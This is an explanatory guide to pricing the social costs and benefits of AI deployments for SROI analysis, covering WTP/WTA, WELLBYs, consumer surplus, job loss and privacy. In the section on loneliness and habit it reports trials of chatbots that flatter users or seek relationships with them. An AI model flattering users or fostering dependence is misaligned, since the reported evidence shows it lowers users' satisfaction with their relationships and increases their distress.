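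If people in the comparison group use the system under study itself, their gains hide part of the deployment's effect, because they could not have used the system without it. To guard against this, the monitors in Sierra Leone logged any use of Gemini in the comparison classrooms. They recorded only two incidents of contact, each involving a student from a comparison classroom who sat in on a Gemini lesson.

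Deadweight is likely to rise each year as public chatbots improve. Suppose the assistant saves claimants 1,000 hours a year, and public chatbots would have saved 20% of those hours in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. The assistant's own contribution is 800, 600 and 400 hours, or 1,800 in total. An analyst who kept deadweight at 20% would claim 2,400. Raising the drop-off rate instead would misstate the cause, because the benefit to claimants has not faded, and raising both rates could deduct the same loss twice.

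Deadweight applies to harms too. If some claimants would have got the same wrong advice from a public chatbot, the assistant did not cause all of their losses. But the office may still be responsible for everyone it misleads. Social Value UK recommends reporting both the gross impact, before any deduction, and the net impact. It mentions an argument by Adrian Henriques that the gross impact matters more for businesses. For a harm such as wrong advice or a false accusation, the gross figure shows how many people the office may need to compensate.

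Suppliers also change the system during a study. Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. Google left the normal updates in place because an ordinary classroom would have received them, so the result is an average over two models. In Tennessee, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically from 29 January 2026, but the researchers detected no change in how often students sent it messages.

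An update is a bigger problem for a before-and-after study. If the supplier installs a new model in the month the office hires ten caseworkers, the analyst cannot tell which change shortened the wait. A comparison group that gets the caseworkers but not the assistant would separate the two effects. The analyst should also record updates and report results before and after each one if there are enough cases.

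Updates also make **drop-off** difficult to estimate. The rate should cover only fading, such as a student forgetting maths. Using a newer model next year will have its own costs, and its results need a separate row. A trial that tests students only once, at the end, cannot provide a drop-off rate. The Sierra Leone results do not show whether the gain will last a month or five years, so the analyst should test the students again later. Until then, a cautious analyst would count only the first year and show longer periods as separate scenarios.

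In education, as at the benefits office, harms can appear later than benefits. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the better practice results came before the worse exam results. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports a similar risk in a trial of AI in teaching. Teachers notice the time saved at once, but damage to their students' learning may not show until a test.

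A drop-off rate cannot describe a harm that grows, so the analyst should enter a separate quantity for each year. Attribution also becomes harder with time, for benefits as well as harms. If a claimant falls into debt a year after a wrong answer, rent increases and illness may have contributed, and the analyst may want to deduct a large share for them. A job the claimant found that year is just as hard to attribute, so the analyst should require equally strong evidence before crediting it to the assistant.

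## Choosing a method to price an effect that has no market price

Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 claimants and its assistant wrongly flags 40 of them for fraud each year. A false accusation has no market price, so its financial proxy depends on the method the analyst uses.

### What a money value measures

Economists define the money value of a change as the sum that matters as much to a person as the change does. They measure it in two ways. Compensating surplus is the sum, paid or received, that would return someone to their original level of wellbeing after the change. Equivalent surplus is the sum that would bring them to the new level if the change did not happen. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) relates the two to willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA):

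| Change | Compensating surplus | Equivalent surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, such as a faster payment | WTP to get it | WTA to forgo it |
| Harm, such as a false accusation | WTA to put up with it | WTP to avoid it |

Both definitions assume some account of what makes a person better off, and Fujiwara (2015) objected that SROI has none. For example, an analyst might add £1 that a claimant would pay for a quicker answer, £1 from a counsellor's price list and £1 that the health service saved, and call the total "£3 of social value". The first pound measures a preference, the second a charge and the third a budget saving, so it is unclear what the total measures.

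Social Value UK agreed that the issue was important. It replied that SROI has a moral basis, which is to reduce inequality and environmental degradation and improve wellbeing, but accepted that this basis needed developing. It did not explain how to trade these aims against one another, for example when an assistant helps most claimants but widens the gap between those who write English well and those who don't. Social Value International's 2026 standards are clearer because they define social value as the value of changes in people's lives and wellbeing, but they still leave the analyst to choose how to measure that value.

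Fujiwara also called SROI's valuation methods outdated and incomplete, and argued that SROI gives more weight to what rich people want. This happens with willingness to pay because people can't offer money they don't have. Distributional weights, which give more value to a poorer person's pound, can correct for this. Social Value UK accepted that analysts needed more guidance on both valuation and overclaiming.

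### Stated preference

In a stated preference survey, the analyst describes a change and asks people how much they would pay for it or accept as compensation for it. Suppose claimants would pay an average of £6 a year for a member of staff to check every fraud flag properly, which would prevent all 40 false accusations. Across 10,000 claimants, that is £60,000, or £1,500 for each accusation prevented.

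People often say they would pay more than they really would. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found that this hypothetical bias averaged 21%. Dividing by 1.21 would reduce the £1,500 to about £1,240. But the bias was larger for expensive and specialty products, and it may be larger again for protection from a false accusation, which nobody has experience of buying.

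Answers can also drift towards a number the interviewer mentions beforehand (anchoring). *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and noted that early experiments found strong anchoring while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. The analyst can test for anchoring by randomly assigning respondents different starting figures.

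Many surveys ask for a yes or no to a single price, like a vote on a new tax, rather than asking an open question. According to Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025), economists think this format gives people a reason to answer honestly if payment would be compulsory and the survey could affect the decision. However, each answer gives little information, since a yes to £5 shows only that the person values the effect at £5 or more. Estimates can therefore be imprecise, especially in a small survey.

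Insensitivity to scale can distort the result much more than a 21% bias. If people would pay £6 whether the check prevents 40 false accusations or 400, the value of preventing one falls from £1,500 to £150. Their answers may express support for fairness in general. The analyst should give each half of the sample a different number of prevented accusations, and distrust the price per accusation if the answers barely differ.

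### Revealed preference

Revealed preference methods infer values from what people do. Hedonic pricing compares the prices of similar houses, for example, to find how much more buyers pay to live near a park. The travel cost method treats the time and money people spend reaching a free service as its price. Suppose a claimant could use the assistant at home but spends £4 on bus fares and an hour of her time to see a human adviser. If her hour is worth £8, she values the adviser's help at least £12 more than the assistant's.

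HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, allows stated preference only where there are no robust revealed preference data. Such data are often unavailable. In its review of 56 civil society studies, the UK government called revealed preference theoretically superior but rarely feasible, and found only one study that used travel costs.

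The method works only if people know what they are choosing between and have a real choice. Claimants may not know that software checks their claims for fraud, and even if they do, they can't take their claims to another office. Their behaviour would therefore suggest that a false accusation does them no harm. Likewise, a claimant who can't afford the bus to the adviser would appear not to value the adviser. House prices have a different problem. Streets near a park may also have better schools, so the analyst may attribute to the park what buyers paid for the schools.

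### Wellbeing valuation

In wellbeing valuation, the analyst asks people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, so nobody has to name a price. The analyst then estimates how much the outcome changes those ratings and converts the difference into money. The change is measured in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. The lower figure comes from the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. The Treasury assumes that people with no health problems rate their lives at 8 and that a rating of 1 is as bad as death. A QALY is then worth seven points:

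£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The upper figure comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. Fujiwara estimated in 2021 that life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 rises by 1.25 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income. The Treasury converted this to the 0 to 10 scale and applied it to average earnings of £30,673:

1.25 × 11 ÷ 7 = 1.96

£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

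The Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint. The range therefore reflects the difference between two methods and leaves out much of the uncertainty within each. In a small survey that the Treasury cites, the point considered as bad as death was about 2 instead of 1. Using 2 would raise the lower figure to £11,693. If the true effect of income were half the estimate, the upper figure would double.

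These remain the official figures. The 2026 Green Book gives no new value and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance, and she announced no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Analysts have to convert the £13,000 to the price year of their study. The Treasury's formula multiplies it by the rise in prices and by the growth in real national income per head raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 25% and real income per head by 2%, a WELLBY would be worth £13,000 × 1.25 × 1.02^1.3, or about £16,670. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), by the British consultancy State of Life, puts the value at £15,300 after inflation. The Treasury also discounts future wellbeing at 1.5% a year for the first 30 years, so a study that applies a higher rate to every outcome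 will undervalue lasting changes in wellbeing.

Suppose a wrong answer from the assistant lowers a claimant's life satisfaction by 0.4 points for three months. The harm is:

0.4 × 3/12 × £13,000 = £1,300

With the Treasury's range, it lies between £1,000 and £1,600.

The method suits large and lasting changes better than small ones. A ten-minute saving on a phone call will hardly affect how people rate their whole lives, but a small error in measuring that effect can greatly inflate the estimated benefit. If the analyst overestimates the effect by 0.05 points for a year across 10,000 claimants, the estimate will be £6.5 million too high. The Treasury has almost no confidence in very small trials of trivial changes.

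The Treasury's guidance compares wellbeing and stated preference values for flooding, from research on customers of the water company Anglian Water:

| Type of flooding | Wellbeing value per property | Stated preference value per property |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The wellbeing values are 1.3 to 2.3 times as high as the survey values. The Treasury suggests that this is partly because they reflect floods that people had experienced, whereas the survey asked about reducing a hypothetical risk. The wellbeing values also depend on the steps that convert the effect on one person into a value per property. Sewage inside the home lowered life satisfaction by 0.508 points, which at £13,000 a point is £6,604 for a full year, so most of the £145,220 comes from those steps.

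### Substitute costs and market prices

An analyst with little money for research may use the price of something similar. For a claimant's anxiety, this might be ten counselling sessions at £60 each, a total of £600. But a three-month subscription to a meditation app at £15 a month would give £45, and the method doesn't show which figure is right. Both are the cost of a possible treatment, which might not work, and the claimant might have paid £3,000 to avoid the anxiety.

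Actual costs are more reliable. If a late benefit payment causes a £30 bank charge, £30 is the right price for that part of the harm, though not for the worry that came with it. Analysts also use savings to public services, such as those from fewer doctor's appointments. The UK government's review warns that these savings can understate the benefit to society because they leave out what better health is worth to the patient.

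### Values from databases and other studies

Most small organisations can't afford their own valuation research, so they take prices from a database. The UK Social Value Bank covers 88 outcomes. HACT, the housing charity that helped to develop it, explains in *Create more impact through your Social Value* that each price combines a wellbeing value, an addition for health and, where relevant, a saving to the state. If the analyst has already listed public savings in another row, that saving can be counted twice. The Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* describes a larger collection, with more than 100,000 values for social and environmental effects.

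NHS Lothian's *Summary of UK Social Value Bank Methodology* (2026) lists deadweight, attribution and drop-off among the bank's adjustments. An analyst should check whether a figure already includes these deductions before applying them.

A database price that is sound for one change can be badly wrong for a similar one. The Treasury's guidance includes an illustrative value of £9,100 a year for reducing loneliness. It applies to a move from being lonely "occasionally" to "hardly ever", which is associated with a 0.7-point rise in life satisfaction, though the guidance describes the causal link as unclear. In the earlier lunch club example, using £9,100 instead of £1,500 would have raised the ratio from 2.55 to 14.3. But if members' life satisfaction had risen by only 0.1 points, the right price would have been £1,300.

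Social Value UK's *Social value all you need to do is ask* warns that value banks make it easy to skip asking people what changed. Organisations may then "play the value bank game", choosing activities for their listed prices. A listed price is not evidence that anyone experienced the outcome, or that the outcome was as large as in the original research.

### Small risks and the value of a statistical life

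Some deployments slightly change many people's risk of death, such as an AI system that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. Analysts price this with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer person would die:

VSL = £20 ÷ (1/100,000) = £2 million

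If the hospital's system instead raised the risk for 500,000 patients by 1 in a million, the expected harm would be half a death, or £1 million.

The £2 million figure is based on what these people said they would pay for a tiny reduction in risk, before anyone knew who would die. None of them agreed to die for that sum. A person facing certain death might give everything they own to survive, and might not accept any amount of money to die. HM Treasury calls the figure the "value of a prevented fatality", states that it is not the value of a life, and says it is not meant for emergencies or rescues. A hospital can use it to choose between safety measures in advance, but not to work out what it owes the family of a patient whom the system has misjudged.

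Insensitivity to scale particularly distorts estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL). If the same people would also pay £20 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, the VSL falls to £200,000.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Willingness to accept is often much higher than willingness to pay for the same thing. The most recent meta-analysis among the sources here, which covers health care, found a fairly modest gap.

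*Valuing healthcare goods and services* (2020) covers 13 papers, in which willingness to accept (WTA) averaged 1.73 times willingness to pay (WTP), with a range of 0.60 to 4.01. It cites an earlier meta-analysis of many kinds of goods, which found an average ratio of 3.28 overall and 6.23 for environmental goods. The ratio also depends on technical choices, such as how researchers treat answers of zero.

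Part of the gap is what standard economics would predict. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for, and each extra pound matters less to someone as they get richer. The Treasury's formulas allow for the second effect. For someone with an income of £30,673 who loses 0.5 points of life satisfaction for a year:

WTA = £30,673 × (e^(0.5 ÷ 1.96) − 1) = £8,913

WTP = £30,673 × (1 − e^(−0.5 ÷ 1.96)) = £6,906

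The ratio is only 1.29, and for a loss of 0.05 points it would be below 1.03. Most of a threefold gap must therefore have other causes. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they ask for more when money can't replace what they lose. Some also name a huge sum to protest the question.

The choice between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept compensation (WTA) depends on what the person is entitled to. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a false accusation assumes the office may impose it unless they pay to prevent it. Someone with a right not to be harmed should be asked for their WTA. HM Treasury similarly prefers compensating surplus, which uses WTP for gains and WTA for harms, on the grounds that people have a right to the status quo.

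However, what people have a right to can differ from the status quo. In the earlier example, the assistant cuts false accusations from 50 to 40 a year. WTA is the better measure for the ten people spared too, because they already had a right not to be falsely accused under the old system. The status quo suggests WTP instead, because ten fewer accusations is a gain compared with the past.

The choice between WTP and WTA can decide whether the assistant shows a net benefit. Suppose its other effects are worth £100,000 a year after costs. At a WTP of £1,500 each, the 40 false accusations cost £60,000, leaving a net benefit of £40,000. If WTA is 1.73 times as high, they cost £103,800, and the result is a net loss of £3,800. At 3.28 times, they cost £196,800, and the net loss is £96,800. Neither ratio comes from research on false accusations, so an analyst who has only a WTP figure should use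 the ratios to test how much the result changes, not to convert WTP into WTA.

The WELLBY does not solve this problem, because the Treasury gives the same price to a point of life satisfaction gained and a point lost. For changes of more than about 0.5 points per person, the Treasury suggests recalculating with compensating surplus to get a high estimate.

### A rule for choosing

The analyst should choose the method separately for each outcome, according to what kind of effect it is and what evidence exists:

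| Effect | Method | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People lost or spent money | The actual amount | Price any distress separately |
| People made a choice that shows the value | Revealed preference | They understood the effect and had a real alternative |
| Many people's risk of death changed slightly | VSL | Nobody yet knows who will die |
| People's lives became better or worse for months or years | Wellbeing valuation | A sound comparison shows how much life satisfaction changed |
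| People understand the effect, but their behaviour doesn't reveal its value | Stated preference, with WTA for harms they have a right to avoid | Answers vary sensibly with the size of the effect |

If no new research is possible, the analyst can use a database value that matches the outcome, the people affected, the size of the change and the price year. A substitute cost is the last resort, and the analyst should also show the result with at least one other plausible substitute.

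Sometimes no method gives a usable price. People may refuse to name a sum, or may not understand the effect well enough to value it. Two defensible methods may give prices so far apart that they lead to opposite decisions. The analyst should then leave the effect out of the ratio and report it alongside in its own units, here 40 people falsely accused a year. The report should state that the ratio is incomplete.

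The analyst can still calculate a switching value, the price at which the decision would change. With £100,000 of other net benefits and 40 false accusations, the switching value is £2,500 per accusation. The office's managers then have to decide whether falsely accusing someone of fraud does less than £2,500 of harm, and defend their decision to claimants.

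## Pricing effects on users

The best-measured benefit of AI to its users is the value of having access to it. Sales figures miss most of this value because most people use free versions. Economists therefore estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Researchers can ask people who already have the product how much money they would accept to go without it.

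### Consumer surplus from generative AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who had used generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The analysis covers 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

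The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each sum. The median is the sum that half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve from $0 to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives the national total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
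| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| National total per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

Collis earlier calculated the total for 2024 at $97 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly from March to July, so the growth came from new users.

The mean is almost eleven times the median because a minority of users named very high prices. About 12% refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute roughly $60 of the $124.50. If they had all required $1,000, the mean would have been about $184.50 and the national total $255 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their $500 cap as conservative. But the question was hypothetical, so the true values may be lower.

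The estimate is already net of subscription fees, because someone who gives up a paid tool also stops paying for it. An analyst who subtracted the fee would count it twice. The estimate also includes some of the value of AI at work, since nearly half of the respondents used it for their jobs. It leaves out suppliers' profits and effects on other people. It reflects harm to users only if they notice it and lower their price as a result.

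An analyst can't use $124.50 as the financial proxy for a single deployment, because it is the price of losing every AI tool at once. A claimant who lost the benefits office's assistant could still phone the office or ask ChatGPT. The analyst should ask claimants how much money they would accept to give up only the assistant, and should pay some of them to do without it so that the answers have consequences. This price already accounts for the alternatives, so the analyst should set deadweight to zero. It also includes the value of the time and worry the assistant saves its users, so the analyst should not count those benefits again in other rows.

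### Products that users wish did not exist

When someone names a price for giving up a product, they assume that everyone else will keep using it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested how much this assumption matters. More than 1,000 American college students said how much they would want to be paid, or would pay, to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers told them that a later offer could depend on their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest.

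| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| The user, and some of the other students | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
| All participating students | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |

A standard surplus calculation would record TikTok as a benefit of $55 per user, but users are $24 worse off than they would be on a campus without it. The $55 includes the value of not being left out while everyone else is on the platform, a problem TikTok itself creates. Non-users wanted TikTok gone even more than users did, and 83% of them were willing to pay something for a campus-wide break.

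The strength of the effect is uncertain. When users named sums, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on the platform and 57% preferred a world without it. The students are also unrepresentative of users in general. But only 5% wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison, so the method does not make every popular app look bad.

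Some evidence suggests similar pressure with AI. In Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager's education. The average rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The researchers also told about half of the parents that, in a study by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted access to AI had lowered test scores by nearly 20%. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effects but were willing to pay just as much. Of this group, 57% said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

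The study shows that these parents would pay partly to keep up with others. It doesn't show that the surplus would turn negative, because the parents never named a sum for removing AI from every school. Users probably also pay partly to keep up wherever they compete, for example for grades or jobs, but this is much less likely when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe.

The benefits office could create such a race by accident if, as in the earlier example, caseworkers dealt first with claims that the assistant helped prepare. Claimants would then pay just to avoid falling behind. To detect this, the analyst can ask claimants for two prices, one for losing the assistant while others keep it and one for everyone losing it.

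### Habit and dependence

Demanding a high price to stop using a product can also be a sign of dependence. If a smoker demands £500 to go a month without cigarettes, that counts as £500 of benefit in a surplus calculation, even when the smoker wishes they had never started.

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to chatbots. The study assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for instance by simulating emotion, and others avoided one.

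After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. But over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health over the four weeks.

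Kirk and colleagues did not ask for prices, but these results suggest that the amount a user would want to be paid to stop using a system could rise even as they enjoy it less. The risk is probably smaller for practical tools. Participants rated the relationship-seeking and distant versions almost equally helpful, and a claimant checking a payment date has little reason to become attached.

The distress of losing a chatbot is real and should count in a study of whether to withdraw one, but not as a benefit in a study of whether to introduce one. An analyst can look for this distress by paying people to stop using the chatbot for two weeks, then asking how much they would want to be paid to stop for two more. If the second price is much lower, part of the first was probably habit. This also affects yearly totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might demand more than 12 times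 the monthly sum to give up AI for a year, but they might demand less if the first month is the hardest.

### Trials of loneliness and social life

Users may not notice that a chatbot is changing their relationships, so researchers have tried to measure this directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT and different conversation topics. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied chatbots that flatter users by affirming whatever they think. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI.

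| | Fang and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 adults | 1,364 American adults | 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day |
| Length | Four weeks | Three weeks | Two weeks |
| Main comparison | Voice or text | Flattering or neutral chatbot | Two weeks or one day without AI |
| Result | Loneliness 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with voice, on a scale from 1 to 4 | Satisfaction with social life 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |

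In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly, and so did time spent with other people. The season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, links companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing a year later, but its participants also chose their own level of use, and only 439 of the 1,182 returned for the second survey.

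The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives better evidence about how a chatbot's design affects users. People who talked to the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as people who talked to the neutral one, but enjoyed that time less. The difference was small, at 0.19 points, or about 0.20 standard deviations. It may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics where flattery could do the most damage, such as a plan to end a friendship.

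In a separate experiment, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% preferred the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was more useful. A surplus survey would count that preference as a benefit and probably miss the loss of satisfaction with friends and family.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to the comparison an SROI analyst needs, which is between using AI and not using it. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. During a two-week break from AI, they saw more people in person and felt better supported, and some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the participants who took it were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found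 no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

The trial has weaknesses. People knew which group they were in. Those who completed the two-week break earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day break, and the larger bonus could itself have improved their lives a little. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. The trial is also too small to price rare and severe harms, such as deaths linked to chatbots.

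### Comparing loneliness with the surplus

An analyst could use WELLBYs, the Treasury's unit of life satisfaction, to convert the loneliness result into money. This takes five steps:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Using AI raises loneliness by as much as the break lowered it | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Life satisfaction | One standard deviation equals one step on the Treasury's loneliness scale, which lowers life satisfaction by 0.7 points | 0.07 points |
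| Duration | The effect stays the same for a month | 0.07 ÷ 12 = 0.0058 WELLBYs |
| Price | A WELLBY is worth £13,000, in 2019 prices, for Americans too | £76 |
| Currency | A pound is worth $1.30 | $99 |

The harm comes to $99 a month, compared with an average surplus of $124.50. The trial's participants used AI more than the average person, so their surplus might be higher. But they had all agreed to stop for $40 a week, which means none of them needed more than about $173 a month to stop.

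The $99 estimate is very uncertain. The published result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, or about $10 to $185 a month, and that range covers only chance variation in the trial. The second step of the calculation is the weakest, because it treats two different loneliness scales as equivalent and assumes that the link between loneliness and life satisfaction is entirely causal. If only half of that link is causal, the estimated harm falls to about $49 a month.

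The trial's wellbeing results can't settle the matter. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a drop of 0.07 points is less than 0.04 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, so they would almost certainly have missed a drop this small.

Subtracting $99 from $124.50 would therefore give a falsely precise net benefit of about $25. It could also count some of the harm twice, if users who had noticed their loneliness had already lowered their price. The analyst should show the surplus and the loneliness estimate in separate rows and report the ratio with and without the loneliness estimate. The comparison still shows that the surplus alone doesn't establish that heavy users are better off, because a loneliness effect too small for most people to notice could cancel much of it.

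### Privacy

Users also give up some privacy when a company stores their conversations, lets staff read them or uses them to train its models. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a way to price this. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary AI plans and could choose neither. The plans differed in monthly price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored content in answers. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature affected people's choices and divided that by the effect of a one-dollar price increase. If human review put people off as much as a $6 rise in the monthly price, its cost would be $6 a month.

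The scenarios used tasks that respondents had themselves given to AI. This makes the choices realistic, since people may guard a question about debt more closely than one about cooking. But the price calculation leaves out cases where respondents chose neither plan, and people who refuse any plan that lets strangers read their conversations may be the ones who care most about privacy.

The price people put on privacy also depends on whether they start with it or have to buy it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card, which they could swap for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, but only about a tenth did. Both groups had the same choice between anonymity and an extra $2, so the difference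 came from which card they started with.

An analyst can't look up a single correct price for privacy. People's behaviour is also a poor guide to its value, because a chatbot's design affects how much they disclose. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt more comfortable sharing personal information with the relationship-seeking versions. Claimants at a benefits office have even less choice, since they may have to disclose their health or debts to get paid. If they have a right to keep those details from the supplier, the analyst should use willingness to accept (WTA) and show willingness to pay (WTP) as a lower figure.

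Suppose the supplier wants to train its models on the conversations of 10,000 claimants. On average, each claimant would pay £1.50 a year to prevent this, but would want £8 a year to allow it. The privacy row is then −£15,000 or −£80,000, and the analyst should calculate the ratio with each. Any money that claimants lose to fraud after a data leak needs its own row.

Even a range this wide can be enough for some decisions. If the supplier would agree not to train on the conversations for an extra £10,000 a year, the office should pay, because both figures are higher than that.

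## Pricing effects on workers

Suppose the benefits office closes a call-centre post that paid £28,000 a year because the assistant now answers the easy questions. The office saves £28,000 a year and the worker loses £28,000, so the two entries cancel out. Society gains the worker's time, which she can now spend on other work. If she moves straight to another job at the same pay, that gain is £28,000 worth of extra work a year. If she is unemployed for six months first, £14,000 of that work never happens. If her next job pays £25,000, the yearly gain is £3,000 smaller. Unemployment may also make her unhappy, which is a further loss that the office's savings don't offset.

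An analyst who counts the wage saving as a benefit but leaves out the displaced worker is assuming that the worker found an equally good job the next day. The opposite mistake is to count the worker's whole salary as a loss to society and ignore the employer's saving.

Redundancy pay and unemployment benefit fit HM Treasury's definition of an economic transfer, which is money that passes from one party to another with no good or service in return. The Treasury lets analysts enter a transfer as both a cost and a benefit or leave it out, but requires them to show who ends up better or worse off. Entering it on both sides changes the ratio of benefits to investment. A project with £300,000 of benefits and £100,000 of investment has a ratio of 3. Adding £50,000 of redundancy pay to both sides cuts it to 2.33, although the net benefit is still £200,000. It is clearer to leave transfers out of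 the ratio and list them separately.

### What losing a job costs

Most estimates of the cost of a lost job come from debates about regulation. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, reports in *The Employment Impact of Regulation* that a worker who loses a job in a weak economy loses nearly three years' earnings. It also reports that people can take up to 20 years to catch up, even after finding work. Kuminoff, Schoellman and Timmins (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and the Welfare Effects of Job Layoffs*, found in simulations of Northern California that earnings losses depend heavily on the state of the economy.

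*Social Costs of Jobs Lost Due to Environmental Regulations* (Bartik, 2013) estimates that each permanently lost job plausibly costs society over $100,000. The published version, *The Social Value of Job Loss*, puts the cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In both, the cost is far less than the earnings attached to the job, because people find other work and free time has some value. Multiplying the call-centre worker's salary by the 20 years to retirement would therefore give a figure that is much too high, £560,000.

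Clark, Flèche and colleagues (2018), in *The Origins of Happiness*, estimated that unemployment also lowers life satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At the Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY, the wellbeing lost in a year of unemployment is worth £9,100 (0.7 × £13,000).

The table below applies these figures to the closed post. It assumes that the assistant saves the wage for five years, discounted at 3.5%, and that the worker loses half as much in a strong job market as in a weak one.

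| | Weak job market | Strong job market |
|---|---|---|
| Office's wage saving | £126,400 | £126,400 |
| Worker's lost earnings | −£84,000 (three years' pay) | −£42,000 (18 months' pay) |
| Lower life satisfaction while unemployed | −£9,100 (12 months) | −£2,275 (3 months) |
| Net gain before the cost of the assistant | £33,300 | £82,125 |

Some of the worker's loss comes after the five years, but it still belongs in the account because the dismissal caused it. The wellbeing estimate has to come from research that holds income constant, or the table would count part of the lost pay twice. That estimate already includes any pleasure people take in their extra free time, so the table doesn't need a separate row for free time.

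### Evidence on AI and employment

By late 2026, the clearest sign that AI was affecting workers was slower hiring of young people in some occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined American payroll records and found no widespread job loss associated with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in June 2026 was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

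Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others, so the 19% is not the share of jobs that disappeared. The declines were mostly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, and came mainly from reduced hiring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports a similar split by age among customer service representatives, the occupation closest to the office's call-centre staff.

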